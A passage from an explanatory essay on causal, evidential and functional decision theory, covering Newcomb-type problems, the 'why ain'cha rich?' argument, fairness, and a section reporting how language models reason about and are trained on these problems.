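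Burgess can reply that the agent's influence over the forecast also changes in Newcomb's problem. This reply seems consistent, but it doesn't cover the opt-out fee in the adversarial offer, because the seller makes her prediction before the buyer faces either choice.

Arif Ahmed presses this kind of objection in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, and *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post about the book, sets out his argument. Two-boxers often appeal to the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it leaves you worse off than some alternative you can identify. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a matching one for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to violate. The buyer who pays the fee does seem to violate it, since he knows he would have been richer if he had refused both of the seller's offers.

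Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend the standard rules differently. They say that Eve's trouble is that she can't bind herself, and that this inability isn't a failure of rationality. Meacham formulates the idea as the "Binding Principle", which says that if a rule has a counterintuitive result only for agents that can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the rule. He rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has more options, and so faces a different problem. Eve isn't helped by the fact that she would have done well in that problem. The principle would be more plausible if no rule could help an agent without the extra options avoid the bad result, but some rules can.

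Meacham's own example is *cohesive decision theory*, which says that an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the outset, given its initial beliefs. The agent needn't have made any commitment, or even thought about the problem before. As with other rules that choose a policy in advance, the agent can still use what it has learned. If Eve follows the theory, she stays in Eden, and an agent who follows it in transparent Newcomb leaves the $1,000.

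The theory has problems too. It implies that a drinker who knows she will probably give in should still go to the bar, because the best plan is to go and stay sober, and the theory evaluates plans as if she will keep to them. The theory also requires a definition of the agent's initial beliefs. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use whatever the agent believed first, and prefers the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence at all. An agent that evaluates plans by what they cause will still take both boxes if the predictor acted before the agent existed.

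### What language models say and do

No existing AI system strictly follows CDT or EDT, but researchers have measured how language models reason about these problems. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created the most systematic test, DTBench. Caspar Oesterheld, who co-invented the adversarial offer, wrote most of the questions. According to Epoch AI, which publishes models' results, the test has 407 scored questions with objectively correct answers and 130 unscored questions about attitudes, such as whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem. Random guessing would score 40%, and the test's creators think a perfect reasoner would score close to 100%.

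Separating the two kinds of question lets researchers test whether models that reason better about decision theory also favour a particular rule. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models that scored higher on the questions with correct answers, or on general tests of ability, were more likely to favour one-boxing. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

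This correlation doesn't show that greater ability repairs the rule. More capable models may just have absorbed more of what one-boxers have written. EDT also loses in several of the problems described above. For example, a model that moved from CDT to EDT would pay the money demanded in the termite letter, which it used to ignore.

Informal tests suggest that a model's preference for one-boxing may not come from a settled rule. Early in 2026, one person gave seven chatbots Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. The tester then asked what they would do if the opaque box could hold only $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing would then average $991 and two-boxing $1,010, so followers of CDT, EDT and FDT would all take both boxes. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok calculated roughly these averages and took one box anyway. These answers are anecdotes, since the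 tester used only a handful of prompts and was sometimes logged into a personal account, but they show that one-boxing in the original problem is weak evidence of the rule a model follows.

Training can also change a model's stated views. In an experiment from August 2026, researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each by how it would do on average against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

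If a share *c* of the group cooperates, a cooperator averages about *c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1 points and a defector about 2*c*. Defectors are always about one point ahead, so the training makes defection more common. As it does, the average score falls from 1 point when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects. The scoring method rewards each answer for exploiting the others and does not account for their all coming from the same model.

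After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers designed the games to make the effect easy to produce, and they think it very unlikely that any company would train a commercial model on games exactly like these. Still, the result shows that the way a capable model is scored in training can lead it to favour CDT, even though the same training makes it do worse against its own copies.

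These attitude tests all record what a model says, and it may act differently. Kundu and colleagues tested behavior more directly by having nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, with ten trials for each setting. When the prompt didn't mention similarity between the players, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models, including Kimi K2.6 before any such training, always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

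That looks like evidential reasoning, and the models' written reasoning often supports this, since they mostly argued that cooperating with a similar player would serve their own interests. But GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity and in none at 100%, a pattern that neither CDT nor EDT would recommend. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same measure as a difference between the players instead of a similarity.

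A model's stated preference is therefore some evidence of how it will reason about a problem described in familiar terms. It is weaker evidence of what the model will do when the same problem is worded differently or comes up during other work. A predictor who wanted to profit by forecasting the model's behavior could learn more from watching it play than from asking which theory it prefers.

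## Whether a lower payoff shows that the rule is wrong

All the problems so far can support the same argument against a decision rule:

1. The agent has accurate beliefs and calculates without error.
2. It predictably ends up with less, on average, than another available policy would have brought in the same problem.
3. The problem is fair, meaning that its payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do in it, not on which rule produced the choice.
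4. If an agent predictably does worse than it could in a fair problem, and neither its beliefs nor its calculations are to blame, its decision rule is.
5. So the agent's rule is wrong.

Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question one-boxers ask two-boxers. Evidentialists use it against CDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares use a version against both CDT and EDT.

The first premise holds for an ideal reasoner by stipulation. But the winner's beliefs matter too, because it may have won by holding false ones. An FDT agent reasons as if its choice today could change a forecast made yesterday, which looks like a mistake about causes. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection themselves and answer that a deterministic CDT agent also imagines things that can't happen when it compares several acts, because it can perform only one of them.

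Schwarz rejects the comparison. He thinks that when we ask what would happen if a two-boxer took one box, we imagine that her deliberation came out differently, which is logically possible. He may be right, but an FDT agent doesn't have to believe that its choice changes the past. It knows the same facts as the CDT agent and differs only in which imagined situations it uses to rank its options. The first premise therefore seems to hold for both agents.

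### The million was never on offer

David Lewis gave the causal theorist's standard answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), which is that two-boxers are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The million was never available to them, since the opaque box was already empty when they chose. They could have $1,000 or nothing, and they took the $1,000. One-boxers could have had $1,001,000 but took only $1,000,000.

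Lewis took this idea from Gibbard and Harper, who concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards people she expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. He preferred to say "pre-rewarded", because the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward. Joyce defended the same answer in a 1999 book. Yudkowsky and Soares summarise his view as saying that we shouldn't think less of an agent for ending up in a situation that punishes people with rational dispositions.

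Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), supports this answer with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. A blue-eyed agent takes one box every month and a green-eyed agent takes both. The blue-eyed agent gets far richer, even though he gives up $1,000 a month and the green-eyed agent gets as much as she can. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor scans brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, then one-boxers are rich because they have the property, just as the blue-eyed agent is rich because of his eyes.

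The strength of the parallel depends on how the predictor works. Eye color is independent of the choice, so a blue-eyed agent could take both boxes and make $1,001,000 nearly every time. If the predictor uses a brain scan that detects only a tendency to take one box, an agent with that tendency could do the same. But if the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, the agent can reliably get the million only by being one that takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this difference. They accept that agents may be unable to choose which procedure they use, but insist that agents can choose what they do. Wells could answer that the copy finished running yesterday, so the agent now has no more control over the copy's output than over its own eye color.

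Lewis hoped that both sides could accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. If they could, a predictor should be able to treat followers of EDT as Newcomb's predictor treats followers of CDT. He therefore imagined that she changes sides and announces that she will now fill the box only for people she expects to go against EDT's advice. This turns out to be impossible:

- If EDT advises taking both boxes, she fills the box for one-boxers. One-boxing is then excellent news, so EDT advises one-boxing.
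- If EDT advises one-boxing, she fills the box for two-boxers, so EDT advises taking both.
- If EDT ranks the options equally, she never fills the box. Taking both is then worth $1,000 more, so the options aren't equal.

Whenever a follower of EDT can see that one choice goes with a million, EDT recommends that choice, so she never knows, as a two-boxer does, that the riches go to people who choose differently from her. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the argument ends in a standoff, because each side can consistently keep its view of whether one-boxers' wealth proves anything. Adam Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument leads to deadlock and doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

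### What counts as a fair problem

For any decision rule, one can easily invent a problem that makes it look bad. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to pick the act whose name comes first alphabetically. This rule does badly in almost every problem, but its followers would get rich if a predictor paid them for following it and punished everyone else. Nobody would conclude from this that the rule is correct, and a two-boxer can argue that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers in the same way.

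Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor doesn't care how an agent reaches its decision. She "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers". An agent that picked whichever option came first in reverse alphabetical order would choose "one" over "both" and get the million too.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat two kinds of problem as unfair. One kind rewards agents for the rule they follow, as when a mind reader gives a million dollars to anyone who follows EDT. The other rewards agents for what they would do in a different problem, as when the mind reader gives the million to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Every rule loses in some problems like these. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems, and they say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

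Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness, however, and they describe a game that shows why fairness is hard to define. Someone has a copy of Fiona, an agent that follows FDT, and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. Suppose, for example, that players choose Left or Right and win $100 if they choose differently from the copy. Carl, who follows CDT, works out that the copy goes Left, so he goes Right and wins $100. Fiona always makes the same choice as her copy and gets nothing.

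Whether this game is fair depends on what we assume the copy does when we imagine Fiona going Right. If the copy still goes Left, Right pays $100 whoever chooses it, and the game meets the definition. If the copy goes Right with her, Right pays Carl $100 and Fiona nothing, so the payoff depends on the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares say the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona, and that we should compare her result with Carl's in a game that punishes acting like *Carl*. But they don't know how to turn every problem that is unfair to one rule into a matching problem that is unfair to another.

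The game is unfair to Fiona only if she can't randomize. If every player has a coin, Fiona and the copy each toss one, and their choices differ half the time. She then averages $50, and so does Carl, who can't do better against a copy that tosses a coin.

In his referee report, Schwarz objects to the word "depends" in the definition. If it means evidential dependence, he says, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz concedes that FDT may do better over the long run in many problems that are fair in some special sense, but he thinks that sense is "tailored to FDT".

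This criticism is right about the game with the copy, which is unfair only if we imagine alternatives as FDT does. It is less convincing about Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs stay the same if we replace the agent's rule with any other that the predictor can read equally well and that leads to the same choices. This test doesn't presuppose FDT, but a problem can pass it even if its payoffs don't measure rationality. Lewis also never claimed that the predictor was checking which theory people believed.

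### Procreation

Schwarz has also proposed a problem in which an agent who follows FDT loses even though nobody is trying to punish anyone. A woman is deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, but she would much rather live miserably than never have existed. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to her, a miserable life 60 and never existing 0. Let *p* be the probability that her father followed FDT, and suppose that he would have had her in any case if he followed some other rule. If she follows FDT, she compares:

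Have children: 60

Have none: *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 100

She has children if *p* is more than 40%. A CDT agent in her place reasons that her father made his choice long ago, so she has no children and her life is worth 100. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have a much worse life than CDT agents in this problem.

A commenter replied that the story can't happen. If the father had children for the same reason as his daughter, then so did his own father, and so on back through the family. But the first ancestor had no father whose choice mattered to him, so he would have stayed childless, and the later generations wouldn't exist. Schwarz answered that he never meant the correlations in his cases to be perfect, so the cases aren't impossible. This seems right, since each ancestor only has to think it fairly likely that his father followed FDT.

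A better reply is that Procreation is unfair in the same way as the game with Fiona's copy. The father follows FDT whichever rule his daughter follows. If she follows CDT, she can stay childless without changing what FDT recommends. If she follows FDT and stays childless, FDT would have recommended the same to her father, and she probably wouldn't exist. The payoff of staying childless therefore depends on which rule she follows. As with the copy, this reply assumes that the father's choice varies with hers, which a causal theorist will deny.

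We can make the problem more even-handed by supposing that each woman's father followed the same rule as she does. Fathers who follow CDT then choose to have no children, so their daughters never exist and get 0, while daughters who follow FDT get 60. If a few CDT fathers had daughters by accident, those daughters get 100 each. CDT then has the higher average payoff unless the average includes the daughters who were never born.

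### When followers of EDT are the poorer ones

A causal theorist can also try to use the argument from lower payoffs against EDT. Arntzenius does this with baseball bets. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary, who follows EDT, whether she will win. She loses an average of $0.70 a game, while a follower of CDT gains $0.70. Arntzenius adds that people who leave the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb get richer than followers of either rule, but he calls them insane and thinks this is hardly an argument that they are more rational.

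Ahmed and Price replied in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) that the baseball example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells, who rejects EDT, agrees that the example fails. EDT never recommends the bet that looks worse at the time. Before the predictor speaks, Mary expects bets on the Red Sox to lose money, but EDT doesn't yet recommend them. Once he has spoken, EDT does recommend the Red Sox, and among people who have heard the same forecast as Mary, those who bet on the Red Sox end up $1 better off.

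The follower of CDT doesn't reliably make money either. Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that she has no beliefs about which bet she will make, but an ideal reasoner has such beliefs. Suppose the predictor tells her she will lose. If she is confident that she will bet on the Yankees, she must also be confident that they will lose, so the Red Sox look better. CDT recommends the Yankees only if she thinks they are more than two-thirds likely to win, which means she thinks she is less than one-third likely to bet on them. Her choice is as unstable as the man's in Death in Damascus. Wells shows that she too would pay a small fee to silence the predictor.

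He then constructs a case that avoids these problems. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay and turns a light on or off as follows.

| | She forecasts that the agent will take the box for free | She forecasts that the agent will pay |
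|---|---|---|
| The box holds the check | On | On or off, by coin toss |
| The box holds the invoice | On or off, by coin toss | Off |

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, a follower of EDT who sees the light on compares:

Pay $3,000: $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000

Take it for free: 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667

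If the light is off, she compares:

Pay $3,000: 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = −$3,667

Take it for free: −$4,000

So she would pay for the box whatever she saw, and would lose $2,000 on average. She can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. So does an FDT agent, because the forecast affects the light but not what is in the box.

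Wells thinks that a difference in wealth shows who chose better only if everyone had an equal opportunity to get rich. Everyone in his game has an even chance of finding the check, so followers of EDT end up poorer only because of their choices. XOR blackmail also meets this condition, since termites are equally common among payers and refusers. The hitchhiker problem and transparent Newcomb don't meet it, because an agent's policy affects how often it gets the ride or the full box.

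Ahmed (2020) replied that the two agents aren't in equivalent situations when they decide whether to look, because each knows which rule she will follow afterwards. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, finds this reply hard to reconcile with Newcomb's problem, where the agents' expectations also differ, since a two-boxer expects an empty box and a one-boxer expects a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't use their greater wealth as an argument for one-boxing either.

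Weatherson adds a game in which the agents' expectations don't differ in this way. A fair coin lands, and only the player sees it. She says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who can predict her strategy almost perfectly, then guesses how the coin landed. If he expects her to say the same thing either way, or if what she says surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
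|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says Up. After tails, a follower of EDT reasons that if she says Down, the demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails, so she will get 44. If she says Up, he will have foreseen that she always says Up and will guess at random, so she will get an average of 34. So she says Down, and over many games she averages (40 + 44) / 2 = 42.

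Weatherson points out that CDT is now a family of theories that agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about games like this one. Dmitri Gallow's version, among others, recommends Up after tails. Agents who follow it always say Up, so the demon always guesses at random, and they average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, not that Gallow's theory is better. If the 400 were less than 60, followers of EDT would do better than followers of Gallow's theory, but that number affects only what happens after heads, when everyone says Up. Which theory does better therefore depends on a number that is irrelevant under both theories in the one situation where they disagree. Weatherson makes an exception for theories like FDT because they assess a whole plan at once. An FDT agent would always say Up when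 the number is 400, but would say Down after tails if it were below 60.

### Whom to count

The second premise of the argument compares averages, so it depends on which people are grouped together. Schwarz argues in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, that the dispute comes down to which people count as facing the same choice. Ahmed counts people who have the same information when they choose. Schwarz counts people for whom everything relevant outside their control is the same, including what is in the boxes. Defenders of FDT count everyone who enters the problem, regardless of what they later see.

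The table shows which choice does better under each method, and by how much. As before, the predictor is right 99% of the time in the first three problems and always right in XOR blackmail, and the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers.

| | Everyone who enters the problem | People who have seen the same thing | People with the same facts outside their control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box, by $979,000 | One box, by $979,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
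| Hitchhiker, in town | Pay, by $979,010 | Refuse, by $1,000 | Refuse, by $1,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb, full box | Leave the $1,000, by $979,010 | Take both, by $1,000 | Take both, by $1,000 |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | Refuse, by $990 | Pay, by $999,000 | Refuse, by $1,000 |
| Mechanical blackmail, letter received | Refuse, by $100 | Pay, by $999,000 | Pay, by $999,000 |

FDT recommends everything in the first column, EDT everything in the second, and CDT everything in the third, so choosing a group more or less means choosing a rule. Schwarz admits that he has no argument for his own method that his opponents would have to accept, and he thinks Ahmed and the defenders of FDT have none for theirs. He concludes that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

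For the same reason, Schwarz doesn't think a decision theory should be judged by how well its followers do on average across a population. He would judge a rule by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and he expects selfish followers of CDT to do best. This test gives rare situations as much weight as common ones, so the refuser who gets the blackmailer's letter counts heavily against FDT, even though only nine refusers in 10,000 get one. Schwarz grants that it makes sense for someone designing an agent to consider which problems it is likely to face.

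CDT sometimes fails even by the causal theorist's own measure, which is how well an agent does given what is already in the boxes. A two-boxer can say that she did as well as she could with those contents, but the buyer in the adversarial offer can't. Suppose he always buys B1. Given the contents of the boxes on the days he buys, he loses $0.25 on average, while declining would have cost him nothing and buying B2 would have made him at least $1.25 on average. If he always buys B2, the same holds with the boxes swapped.

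Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* explores this difficulty in a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe proposes judging a choice against what the alternative would have earned over the same series of boxes. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, when Chloe takes both boxes, the million is there one time in ten. She averages $101,000, while taking one box on those same occasions would have averaged $100,000.

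Erica replies with a game in which $100 is behind either a black door or a white one. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has put it behind the door she expects the player *not* to choose. A player who always picks black averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by picking white in those same games. Always picking white has the same fault, so both choices are wrong under Chloe's proposal.

Chloe then suggests that the player should be evenly undecided, so that neither door looks better, and she calculates that this strategy is worth $50. Erica points out that if the predictor can foresee which door the player will pick, the strategy still earns only $20. Chloe eventually concludes that rational people are the ones whose choices create the most wealth over the long run, even if they don't end up with the most. This view still links riches to rationality, but a one-boxer has little reason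 to accept it, because it separates the wealth an agent creates from the wealth she can expect to have.

### Letting the rules compete

A policy spreads if agents with it leave more descendants on average, whatever those agents saw, so natural selection might seem to settle which group to count. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper makes FDT compete directly with other rules.

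In his hitchhiking example, the payers' advantage can add up quickly. The driver is right 70% of the time, and so rescues 70% of payers and 30% of refusers. Suppose payers and refusers start out in equal numbers, each generation crosses the desert once, and all survivors leave the same number of children, who inherit their policy. Payers then make up 70% of the population after one generation and about 98.6% after five.

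A contest like this assumes that children inherit a policy and that predictors can detect it. Its result also depends on which problems the agents meet and how often. Payers take over if there are many accurate drivers, but followers of FDT die out if someone hunts them down. Schwarz makes the same point about ranking rules by their success over a lifetime.

Selection can also change what agents want instead of how they choose. In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins serve five years if they both confess and one year if they both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose a twin cares as much about her sister's sentence as about her own. If her sister stays silent, their combined sentence is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If her sister confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence dominates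 confessing, so a follower of CDT stays silent. A population could therefore evolve to cooperate with relatives while still following CDT, and its success wouldn't show that its members reasoned like FDT agents.

A trait can also spread without being rational. If payoffs determined how many children people had, blue-eyed agents in Bluecomb would outbreed everyone else, and blue-eyed two-boxers would outbreed blue-eyed one-boxers. When a hitchhiker's driver detects only insincerity, travellers who sincerely expect to pay and then change their minds in town have the highest average payoff. Selection would therefore favour travellers with false beliefs about themselves, whom the first premise of the argument excludes.
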